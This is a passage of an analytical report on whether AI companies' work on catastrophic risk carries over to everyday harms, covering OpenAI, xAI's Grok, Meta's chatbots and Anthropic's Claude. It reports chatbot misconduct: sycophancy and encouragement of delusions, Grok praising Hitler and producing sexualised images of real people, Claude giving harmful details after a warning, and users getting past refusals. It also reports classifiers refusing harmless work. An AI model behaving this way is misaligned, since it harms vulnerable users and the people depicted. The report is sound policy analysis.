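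State governments have since linked ChatGPT's treatment of users to OpenAI's handling of autonomous agents. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Montana, each sued OpenAI. They accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent. The same complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

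The states argue that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing. That could have contributed to both the sycophancy and the break-in, but listing them in one complaint doesn't show that they share a cause. OpenAI missed the sycophancy partly because it had no test for it, whereas it had foreseen the kind of danger behind the break-in. Even if testing was poor in both cases, a better sycophancy test would not have prevented the break-in. The eight suits were still at the allegation stage when *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) discussed them in December.

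### What made OpenAI change its tests

The Raine lawsuit cannot have been the original cause. On 2 May 2025, almost four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. When it launched GPT-5 in August, also before the lawsuit, it said it was working on better mental health tests. The threat of lawsuits may still have mattered, because another chatbot company, Character.AI, had been facing a wrongful-death suit since October 2024.

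Publicity probably had more to do with the first changes. OpenAI withdrew the April update after seeing how people reacted, and thanked those who had spoken up. It says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. That may well be true, but the company already had researchers studying emotional reliance, and it decided to make their work part of the launch process only after the public failure.

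The Raine case seems to have added urgency. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards had sometimes failed people in distress, and it listed improvements it was working on, including safeguards for long conversations. It later said it would soon strengthen protections for teenagers and send some conversations with distressed users to its reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of October it had redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added the new tests. Some of this work must have started before August, so the lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI announced it more than whether OpenAI did it.

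None of this suggests that concern about catastrophe led OpenAI to look for harm to distressed users. If it had, the company would probably have tested for emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update went wrong, since its researchers were already studying it. Experience with severe risks may have helped afterwards, because staff were used to the idea that a failed test can stop a launch and already had a review they could add new tests to. But OpenAI still has no published threshold for emotional reliance that could force a pause, as its threshold for cyberattacks did with Astra.

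## xAI and Meta: concern without the apparatus, and the apparatus without the concern

OpenAI had both leaders who talked about catastrophe and a working set of launch tests, so we can't tell from its record which matters more. xAI and Meta each come closer to having only one. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, is among the best-known people to warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, but his company employed very few people to prevent harm. Meta has a large apparatus of staff, automated tools and procedures for moderating Facebook and Instagram, which it has done for years. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted only after a recent change of leadership.

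The evidence suggests that a leader's concern was not enough for xAI to handle ordinary harms well, and that experience with moderation was not enough to make Meta's chatbots safe for teenagers. The evidence is stronger for xAI, because much of what we know about Meta's chatbots comes from allegations in a lawsuit.

### Musk's concern and xAI's safety staff

Musk personally supported SB 1047, a failed California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. But xAI was silent on most policy questions, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw a gap between what Musk said and what his company did.

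The gap was especially wide in staffing. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The figure comes from two unnamed sources. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build a cyberweapon. So xAI was short of staff even for the kind of risk Musk warned about.

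xAI did publish a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some of its threat modelling useful. But no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and nobody had clear authority to make that decision. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The xAI case can show whether a worried leader is enough, but not whether good practice on severe risks would have helped with everyday ones, because xAI had so little of that practice.

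xAI's safety leaders also kept leaving. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, the same month that xAI added its image-editing tools to X, the social network Musk also owns. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. By then xAI had begun recruiting for its safety team, after a scandal over the images those tools produced.

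### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Four days later, it praised Hitler on X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

xAI blamed a software update from late on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt. On 12 July it apologised.

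Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The explanations could all be partly right, since a bad instruction can bring out something the model learned in training. But deleting old code only removes a bad instruction, while a fault in the underlying foundation model may need new training. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed the cause or only the trigger.

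xAI had already had trouble controlling changes to Grok. In February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. If he was right, one employee's change reached the public before anyone stopped it.

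A simple check before launch might have caught both problems. Staff could have asked each new version a few hundred provocative questions and held it back if the answers were bad. This habit ought to carry over from work on severe risks, because noticing that a chatbot is praising Hitler takes little specialist knowledge. After the July posts appeared, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Any earlier check on Grok's posts must have been weak or missing.

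In September 2025, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts. It fined X €120 million that December, but the fine was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data, as IT-Online reports.

### The sexualised images

After xAI added its image-editing tools to X, anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and many users asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

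That works out at over 11,000 images an hour. Bloomberg reported a lower rate of about 6,700 an hour over a single day. The figure for children is also an estimate. It counts sexualised images that seem to show a child, a broader category than images a court would find illegal. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

The company at first blamed its users. On 4 January, X warned that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes get an unexpected result, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately.

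Employees' accounts don't fit that explanation. One person who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. If that estimate is right, users usually didn't need to hack it. Users were also complaining publicly, and one post on the subject in June drew more than 27 million views.

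xAI first limited image generation to paying users, which led critics to accuse it of making money from abuse. On 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal. This came 17 days after the start of the period that the Center studied, and about seven months after the widely viewed complaint. Even then, the Guardian found that people could make the images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Reuters found that Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

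xAI had disabled Grok within a day when it praised Hitler, and it could presumably have switched off image editing just as fast. Part of the reason it didn't may be that the images brought attention, while the antisemitic posts were simply an embarrassment. Musk had been pressing staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its position in the app stores. The publicity may have caused that growth more than the images themselves, but either way xAI had a commercial reason to be slow.

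Several authorities are investigating. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal case into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) called it a test of whether Europe enforces the rules it already has. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, 2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and three teenagers filed a class action against xAI in March.

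Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional view on whether X had broken the law. British law didn't let Ofcom investigate images created in the separate Grok app, but the company, now called SpaceXAI, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there after Ofcom approached it. It later stopped British users from generating pornography with Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. Regulatory pressure evidently changed the product in ways that Musk's general worries about AI had not.

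### X's moderators and Grok

Grok is also a test of whether existing moderation carries over to generative AI. X already had safety teams, filters and procedures for reporting content, but they offered little protection against Grok.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. But according to Siddiqui and colleagues, the safety teams found it difficult to work out which team at xAI to contact. Naming a contact person would have taken almost no effort.

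X's filters were harder to adapt to Grok. The usual way to find child sexual abuse material is to match each image against a database of known illegal ones, and an image that Grok has just made isn't in any database. Unlike a classifier, a filter that relies on matching therefore can't easily be reused for a product like Grok.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk assessment reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". On protecting minors, X mostly discussed checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which doesn't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it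 is either part of X or a related system, but the European Commission has yet to decide.

### Permissive rules and poor risk management

Some of what critics dislike about Grok reflects values xAI chose. Musk markets it as "maximally truth-seeking" and less "woke" than its competitors, and xAI launched it as an edgy, occasionally vulgar chatbot. He says that with adult settings enabled in the United States, Grok allows "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much like an R-rated film.

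There is a reasonable case for rules like these. Adults choose to see the material, it shows no real person, and a company that bans lawful expression imposes its own taste on millions of people. A strict chatbot may also refuse to discuss sex, violence or politics with people who have good reasons to ask. Someone can disagree with the policy without thinking the company is careless. If an index counted every crude joke or naked cartoon as a safety failure, permissive companies would score badly even if they controlled their products well.

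A better test of risk management is whether the product does what the company says it should. Grok failed this test in both episodes. xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts rather than defending them as free expression. Musk defended nudity involving imaginary adults, but the images showed real people, some of them apparently children. An appeal to users' freedom also doesn't answer the complaint of a person whose photograph was edited, because she is neither the speaker nor the audience. One of those people was the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk. Grok made images of her bent over in dental floss and of her on fire.

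A company can pass this test by promising very little. X's January promise to block the generation of sexualised images of real adults applied only where the law prohibits them, so an image could comply with X's stated rule and still humiliate somebody. Whether that rule is acceptable is a question of ethics and law that good risk management can't settle.

But permissive rules do make risk management harder. A company that bans all nudity can block anything that looks like it, while a company that allows some has to distinguish adults from children and real people from fictional ones, so it needs better filters and more reviewers. xAI instead loosened its protocols on sexual content by the summer of 2025, when its safety team had two or three people. Someone who accepts Musk's values could still consider this reckless.

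### Meta's chatbots and the warnings of its staff

Meta had moderators and tools. It says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since last year, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them (Infokava, *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*). If this kind of experience carried over by itself, Meta should have been well placed to protect children who use its chatbots.

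Court filings unsealed in January 2026 suggest otherwise. New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from the company's trust and safety staff. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called this "a flawed and inaccurate picture" based on selected documents.

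If the allegation is true, Meta's moderation experience partly carried over to generative AI. The staff understood a new product well enough to see the danger, and their warnings reached someone who could act on them, whereas staff at X had trouble even finding the right team. But Meta's integrity staff evidently had no power to stop Zuckerberg, so their knowledge did not change the decision. If Stone is right about the documents, we know much less about what the staff advised and what Zuckerberg approved.

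The case later went to trial. According to the Future of Life Institute, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms rather than its chatbots. Before the trial, Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots.

Meta could have defended romantic chatbots as a choice of values, as Musk does with nudity. The argument is fairly strong for adults, since plenty of people enjoy romantic fiction and a chatbot can offer something similar. It is much weaker for children, because it relies on users being able to judge what is good for them. Stone instead replied by disputing the state's account.

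Meta's apparatus may also have been less effective than its size suggests, even on its older products. In October 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had failed to assess the risks of the Instagram Instants feature properly before launching it. In December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had underestimated the risk of scam advertisements. Infokava, relaying other outlets' coverage, reports that Meta had acknowledged this risk in four annual reports, but that neither the reports nor its approach changed much. Meta "categorically" rejects the Commission's finding.

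If the regulators are right, Meta's moderation was never excellent, so its difficulties with chatbots don't show that excellent moderation failed to carry over. X left Grok out of its risk reports. Meta allegedly wrote the risk down every year and carried on as before, which is closer to paper safety.

### Meta's safety framework

While courts were hearing cases about its chatbots, Meta was improving its work on severe risks. It rose to fourth place in the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, although its overall grade was still only a D+. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, provisions on loss of control, and more testing by its own staff and outsiders. But reviewers complained that the framework narrows which risks count, doesn't disclose its thresholds, and gives the board no power over model releases.

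Threat modelling for cyberattacks, pathogens or loss of control draws on different expertise from moderating posts on Meta's platforms.

Meta's moderators have spent years dealing with fake accounts and scams, so manipulation is probably the severe risk they could have helped with most. Yet the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's evaluations left manipulation out. Meta may run tests that it hasn't published, but if it doesn't test for manipulation, the moderators apparently had little influence on what the company tests for.

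Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and Meta's bounties now also cover factors in catastrophic risk. This is the clearest sign of carry-over at Meta, though the practice comes from computer security rather than content moderation. Meta also puts visible labels and invisible watermarks on realistic images made with its AI, which helps moderators recognise them when people post them.

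Meta's treatment of critics could contribute to both kinds of risk. Reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee worried about a weapons test would have much the same reason to keep quiet as one worried about harm to teenagers.

### How different the two companies are

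xAI and Meta aren't perfect opposites. Both are connected to a large social network and earn more when people stay longer, and in each a powerful founder takes a close interest in the product. Meta's leaders also seem to have become more concerned about severe risk, so it fits the role of the unworried company less well in 2026 than it did before.

The comparison still suggests that neglect carries over between kinds of risk more easily than care does. xAI had hardly any safety staff and no clear authority to stop a release, which exposed it to every kind of risk at once, and its grades were poor for both present-day harms and severe risks. Meta's safety framework got better, but the improvement didn't extend to present-day harms, where its grade fell. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, because cutting shared staff weakens everything they work on,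 while a new procedure usually helps only with the risk it was written for.

According to former employees or court filings, staff at both companies foresaw the danger to ordinary people but could not stop it. Musk and Zuckerberg had enough control to stop it, so it matters a great deal whether they worry about that particular harm. Musk could believe that AI might one day endanger humanity and still see no reason to delay a popular image editor.

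## Anthropic: a company founded on severe risk and its record on ordinary harms

xAI had a worried founder and hardly any safety staff, while Meta had plenty of moderators but came late to worrying about severe risk. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has both the worry and the staff. It presents itself as a company that puts safety first, and the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If concern about severe risk improves the handling of ordinary harms anywhere, it should do so here.

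Anthropic's management of severe risk carries over to ordinary harms to some extent. The company uses some of the same staff and testing methods for both, and Claude does comparatively well with users in distress. But Anthropic has taken less care over its users' privacy, and in 2026 it withdrew its best-known promise about severe risk.

### What the two kinds of work share

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers catastrophic risks, while a separate Usage Policy sets out what customers may not do with Claude. Yet the company describes staff under one name, Safeguards, as working on both kinds of risk. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) credits a Safeguards research team with a new way to stop people getting round Claude's refusals, for instance on chemical and biological weapons. In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic says its Safeguards team also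 leads the work on how Claude responds to people who want emotional support. This is fairly close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation against separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, although a shared name doesn't show how closely the people work together.

Anthropic's tests for severe and ordinary harms have more in common than its documents on them do. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the two, staff tested the model in 16 areas of the Usage Policy and in seven languages. To test longer conversations, in-house policy experts describe an imaginary user with aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the part. Anthropic uses this method for biological weapons, violent extremism, child safety and suicide. The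 method works for any subject, but people still have to decide what counts as a good answer in each. Because each area has its own marking criteria, Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

Anthropic also tests for manipulation before release, whereas OpenAI prefers to monitor for it afterwards. Staff measure how well a version of the model without the usual safety training can plan and run a covert influence campaign. OpenAI uses a similar version of its models in its weapons tests. Anthropic's staff separately check whether the ordinary model agrees to help with such a campaign, using 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. This looks like the kind of reuse of weapons-testing methods that OpenAI could have tried when it stopped tracking persuasion.

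However, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the people being influenced were simulated. These doubts are reasonable, but a test can't do much to stop a launch if the company doesn't trust its high scores.

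Monitoring also covers both kinds of risk. Classifiers scan conversations for misuse and for signs of a crisis, and Anthropic has procedures for cases it learns of in other ways, such as through a report from another user. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

Anthropic's formal oversight of severe risk is also unusually well developed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which the median company scored zero. But the score covers only Anthropic's promises about severe risk, so it doesn't show whether this executive also oversees content policy.

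### Retraining a weapons classifier for another harm

To build a classifier for weapons questions, developers write down what they want to catch and what they want to let through. They gather or generate examples of both, train a model to tell them apart, and choose a score above which the system acts. The classifier may screen the user's request or Claude's reply.

Much of the work behind the weapons classifier could be reused for self-harm, including the training method, the software that runs the classifier alongside the chatbot and the system for recording what it flags. Engineers could even continue training the same classifier on self-harm examples, since it already handles ordinary language.

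Better engineering would help too. Anthropic's prototype classifier withstood thousands of hours of expert attempts to get past it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. An updated version raised refusal rates by only 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported another version that needed much less computing and refused fewer requests. If a classifier costs less to run, a company can more easily afford one for each additional harm.

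Definitions and examples written for weapons can't be reused for self-harm. Experts can list the weapons knowledge that a novice lacks and shouldn't get, but the same sentence about self-harm might come from someone in danger, a novelist or a nurse. Anthropic's self-harm classifier therefore flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide. The company has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience, on how Claude should handle these conversations.

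Developers must also decide how many errors they can tolerate for each kind of risk. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 0.38 percent of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The classifier would flag 1,425 of them along with about 3,800 other people, so 27 percent of its alarms would be correct. If only one user in a million wanted help with a weapon, a classifier with the same error rates would still raise about 3,800 false alarms to find that person.

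Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. On claude.ai, the self-harm classifier brings up a banner with helplines and other support, which someone who doesn't need it can ignore. If the company reported every flagged person to the police, 3,800 mistakes would be unacceptable. A false alarm about weapons may block a biologist's legitimate question, but a missed case could be catastrophic, so a company may reasonably accept many false alarms. Anthropic says it chose such a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers, which still block some harmless work.

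Classifiers can be reused to detect different kinds of harm, but not to write the reply. For weapons, blocking the dangerous answer is mostly enough. When a classifier detects a self-harm crisis, Claude still has to write a helpful reply, and it can't get that skill from a classifier.

Anthropic doesn't mention its weapons classifiers when it describes its self-harm classifier, so engineers may have built the two independently. But the company does report one case in which safeguards against one kind of risk helped with another. In tests, simulated users asked for technical help with systems that generate or distribute child abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. A few of Claude's responses gave some assistance, but such responses became less frequent when Anthropic added production safeguards, such as its classifiers against cyberattacks. Those classifiers presumably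 help because both kinds of request involve harmful software, so they would do little to protect a distressed teenager.

### Self-harm and child safety

Anthropic publishes fairly detailed results on suicide and child safety. The figures in this table are self-reported and come from the September system card for Fable 5.1. They show how often the model's response was acceptable, with and without the claude.ai system prompt.

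| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in all 16 areas, single message | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety, single message | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, long conversation | 84% (±6) | 100% |

Claude almost always handles a single alarming message well. It has much more trouble with long conversations, and without a system prompt it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60 percent of those about self-harm. It does better on claude.ai, mostly because of written instructions about how to treat the user, which are easy to change.

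But people also use Claude through products that other companies build on it. For child safety, Anthropic encourages those companies to add protective instructions, and its Usage Policy requires customers who serve minors to add further safeguards. Anthropic also runs extra safeguards on these products, which it says reduce the problem. It still leaves more to other companies here than it does with weapons. Every ordinary customer of Fable 5.1 gets the strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and customers must pass vetting to have them relaxed. The difference is partly sensible, because a coding tool has little use for instructions about comforting people. But it also means that a careless company can more easily build a product that responds badly to distressed users than one that helps make a pathogen.

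The results do not show steady progress either. In its earlier post on wellbeing, Anthropic reported that its late-2025 models Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 handled 86 and 78 percent of long self-harm conversations appropriately without a system prompt. For the 2026 models in the September system card, the figures range from 54 percent for Mythos 5 to 69 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic regularly updates its tests, so the later ones may simply be harder. But when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged some regressions in how they discussed suicide and self-harm. A similar fault in a weapons test would have been alarming, but this one did not stop the launch. Anthropic largely dealt with the regressions by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and users of the website may hardly have noticed them.

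Claude's scores in different areas don't rise together, though they should if training made it more careful in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health.

Some weaknesses do cut across policy areas. In several of them, Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or gave way on a limit it had already set. A model that learned to hold to its judgement through a long conversation might therefore become safer on both extremism and self-harm. That ability would be the kind of shared cause that seemed to matter in the mines.

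Outside tests suggest that Anthropic does not grade its own models very leniently. It found that Claude Sonnet 5, without a system prompt, failed in 37 percent of long self-harm conversations. The Singapore test's figure for the same model was fairly close, at 46.7 percent, though that test used different criteria. But Anthropic said only briefly that the mental health results of Opus 5.5 matched those of Opus 5. Readers could not tell from this how quickly Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help in the refusal test by Nepal and colleagues.

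Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also reached a mixed verdict. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 in January and February 2026 and rated Claude a "moderate" risk overall. They praised it for staying firm in a crisis, directing people to a helpline and refusing to pose as a friend. But its caution often didn't last from one conversation to the next. Sometimes it gave a warning and then supplied details that undermined it. For example, it explained how to conceal scars before asking whether they came from self-harm. Anthropic's experts described a similar fault in Fable 5.1's responses about illegal drugs.

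Claude.ai is only for adults, and Anthropic says it closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. But Claude kept talking to testers who gave substantial evidence of being teenagers. Common Sense Media thinks teenagers shouldn't use Claude for emotional support at all.

### Flattery

Anthropic began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before it had released a model to the public. OpenAI still had no such test in its launch process three years later, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

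Anthropic tests its models with an automated audit, in which one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model grades the transcript, and people check some of the grades. In its system cards, Anthropic uses this audit to help assess whether a model might deceive people or act against their wishes, which matters for loss of control. In its post on wellbeing, it used the same kind of audit to measure flattery and the encouragement of delusions. A method used for severe risk thus also helps with harm to ordinary users, which is among the most direct examples of carry-over at any AI company.

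Anthropic's models from late 2025 scored 70 to 85 percent lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Anthropic also said they beat every other leading model on a public version of the audit. Anthropic reported these results itself, but outsiders can run the public version.

Anthropic's newer models did much worse on a harder test, which asked them to continue older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 managed 16.5 percent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 37 percent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users and reduced the tendency in Opus, giving up some resistance to flattery in its stronger model. It faced the same conflict between being liked and being useful that OpenAI had mishandled.

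In later work, Anthropic changed its training data on personal advice and found half as much sycophancy about relationships in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Other kinds of advice improved too. The improvement spread between subjects rather than between kinds of risk, but it suggests that developers can sometimes correct the same fault across topics without treating each one separately.

### Privacy and copyright

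Anthropic has been less protective of what people tell Claude, which may include details of an illness or a failing marriage. According to Common Sense Media, it extended the time it keeps conversations from 30 days to five years. It also uses them to train new models unless users find the setting and turn it off.

A generally cautious company would probably have asked people to opt in before training on their chats. Anthropic asks users to opt in before its health feature can read their medical records, and says it doesn't train on that data. It evidently can design a stricter arrangement, but it chose a looser one for ordinary chats. More training data is valuable to any developer, so the choice fits the idea that a company's care depends on what it would have to give up.

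Work on severe risk can conflict with privacy. To catch someone planning a weapon, a company must scan conversations and keep some of them as evidence. Anthropic's work on flattery also required conversation data. Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and sorted them with a classifier to learn what kinds of advice people seek. This research may well make Claude a better adviser, but someone who cares mainly about confidentiality could reasonably object to it.

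Anthropic's concern about catastrophe offers little guidance on copyright, another ordinary harm. According to Hindustan Times, the company's prospectus lists disputes over how developers train their models among its business risks. This disclosure is a warning to investors about what such disputes could cost, and it is little evidence of how much care the company takes with authors' work.

### Military use

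The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of principle, because it cost Anthropic money. The US military demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first concern involves severe risk and the second involves civil liberties, so in this case the company held its position on both.

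But Anthropic had earlier dropped a ban on military applications, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

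If Amodei was right about the human decision, Anthropic kept to its stated limit, and nobody has shown that its model contributed to the deaths. Even so, his answer reveals a gap in the company's risk management. Anthropic uses software to detect users in distress on claude.ai, but its chief executive could not say what its product had done in a war. Armies have reasons to keep their operations secret from suppliers, and the monitoring that works on a public website may be impossible in military operations. If so, Anthropic must largely trust the customer to follow any limit on military use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic set up stronger safeguards for such uses.

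### The withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic built part of its reputation on a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Common Sense Media, the company pledged not to train models above a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee beforehand that adequate safety measures were in place. Anthropic removed that promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. It now promises to be open about risks and to match its competitors' safety efforts, and says it may delay development if it considers itself the leader in AI and judges the risks significant.

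Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Common Sense Media finds this reasonable in the current market, but points out that any company that wants to move faster could say the same. The argument would apply equally to ordinary harms. For example, a company could decline to make its chatbot less flattering by arguing that users would leave for a rival that flatters them more.

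The change also means Anthropic has less that it could extend to self-harm. Its revised policy relies more on judgement, which is harder to copy and easier to bend than a firm rule about when to stop. The framework earned the top score among the twelve companies before the revision.

Anthropic still makes some sacrifices for safety. It disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid it. A document meant to sell shares would naturally do so, and it isn't a very good guide to how the company behaves.

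Mowshowitz has also questioned how Anthropic applies the thresholds it still has. In November it released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI was making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate was for another internal model, though he considered the two reasonably close. He accepted the company's judgement on biological weapons. Like the inconclusive manipulation test, the dispute shows how much discretion a company has in interpreting its own results.

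Neither the weaker policy nor these disputes had an obvious effect on how Claude treats vulnerable users. Anthropic reported regressions on self-harm four months after it withdrew the pledge, but no evidence connects the two, and Fable 5 responded appropriately in every long self-harm conversation in the claude.ai test. This is some evidence against the view that a single culture of caution governs how a company handles all risks, since a retreat on severe risk should then affect its handling of other risks too.

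### Other explanations for the good record

Anthropic might do well on ordinary harms for reasons unrelated to its worries about catastrophe. It has few teenage users, and Common Sense Media notes that Claude has no companion features, and no streaks or notifications to keep people coming back. Fewer vulnerable users should mean fewer tragedies and lawsuits, even if the chatbot is no safer. But a difference in users can't explain why Claude did much better than Grok in tests with the same simulated users in crisis.

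Claude doesn't generate images or videos, so it could not have caused a scandal like the one over Grok's sexualised pictures. Common Sense Media calls it responsible to leave these functions out. Anthropic may have left them out to be responsible, or because it expected to make more money from office software. Either way, the absence of such a scandal doesn't show how well Anthropic would control an image generator.

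Better disclosure probably improves Anthropic's grades in the *AI Safety Index*, but it can't explain the company's results in the outside tests. Anthropic also isn't open about everything, as shown by the low score Reuel and colleagues gave it for reporting on social impacts.

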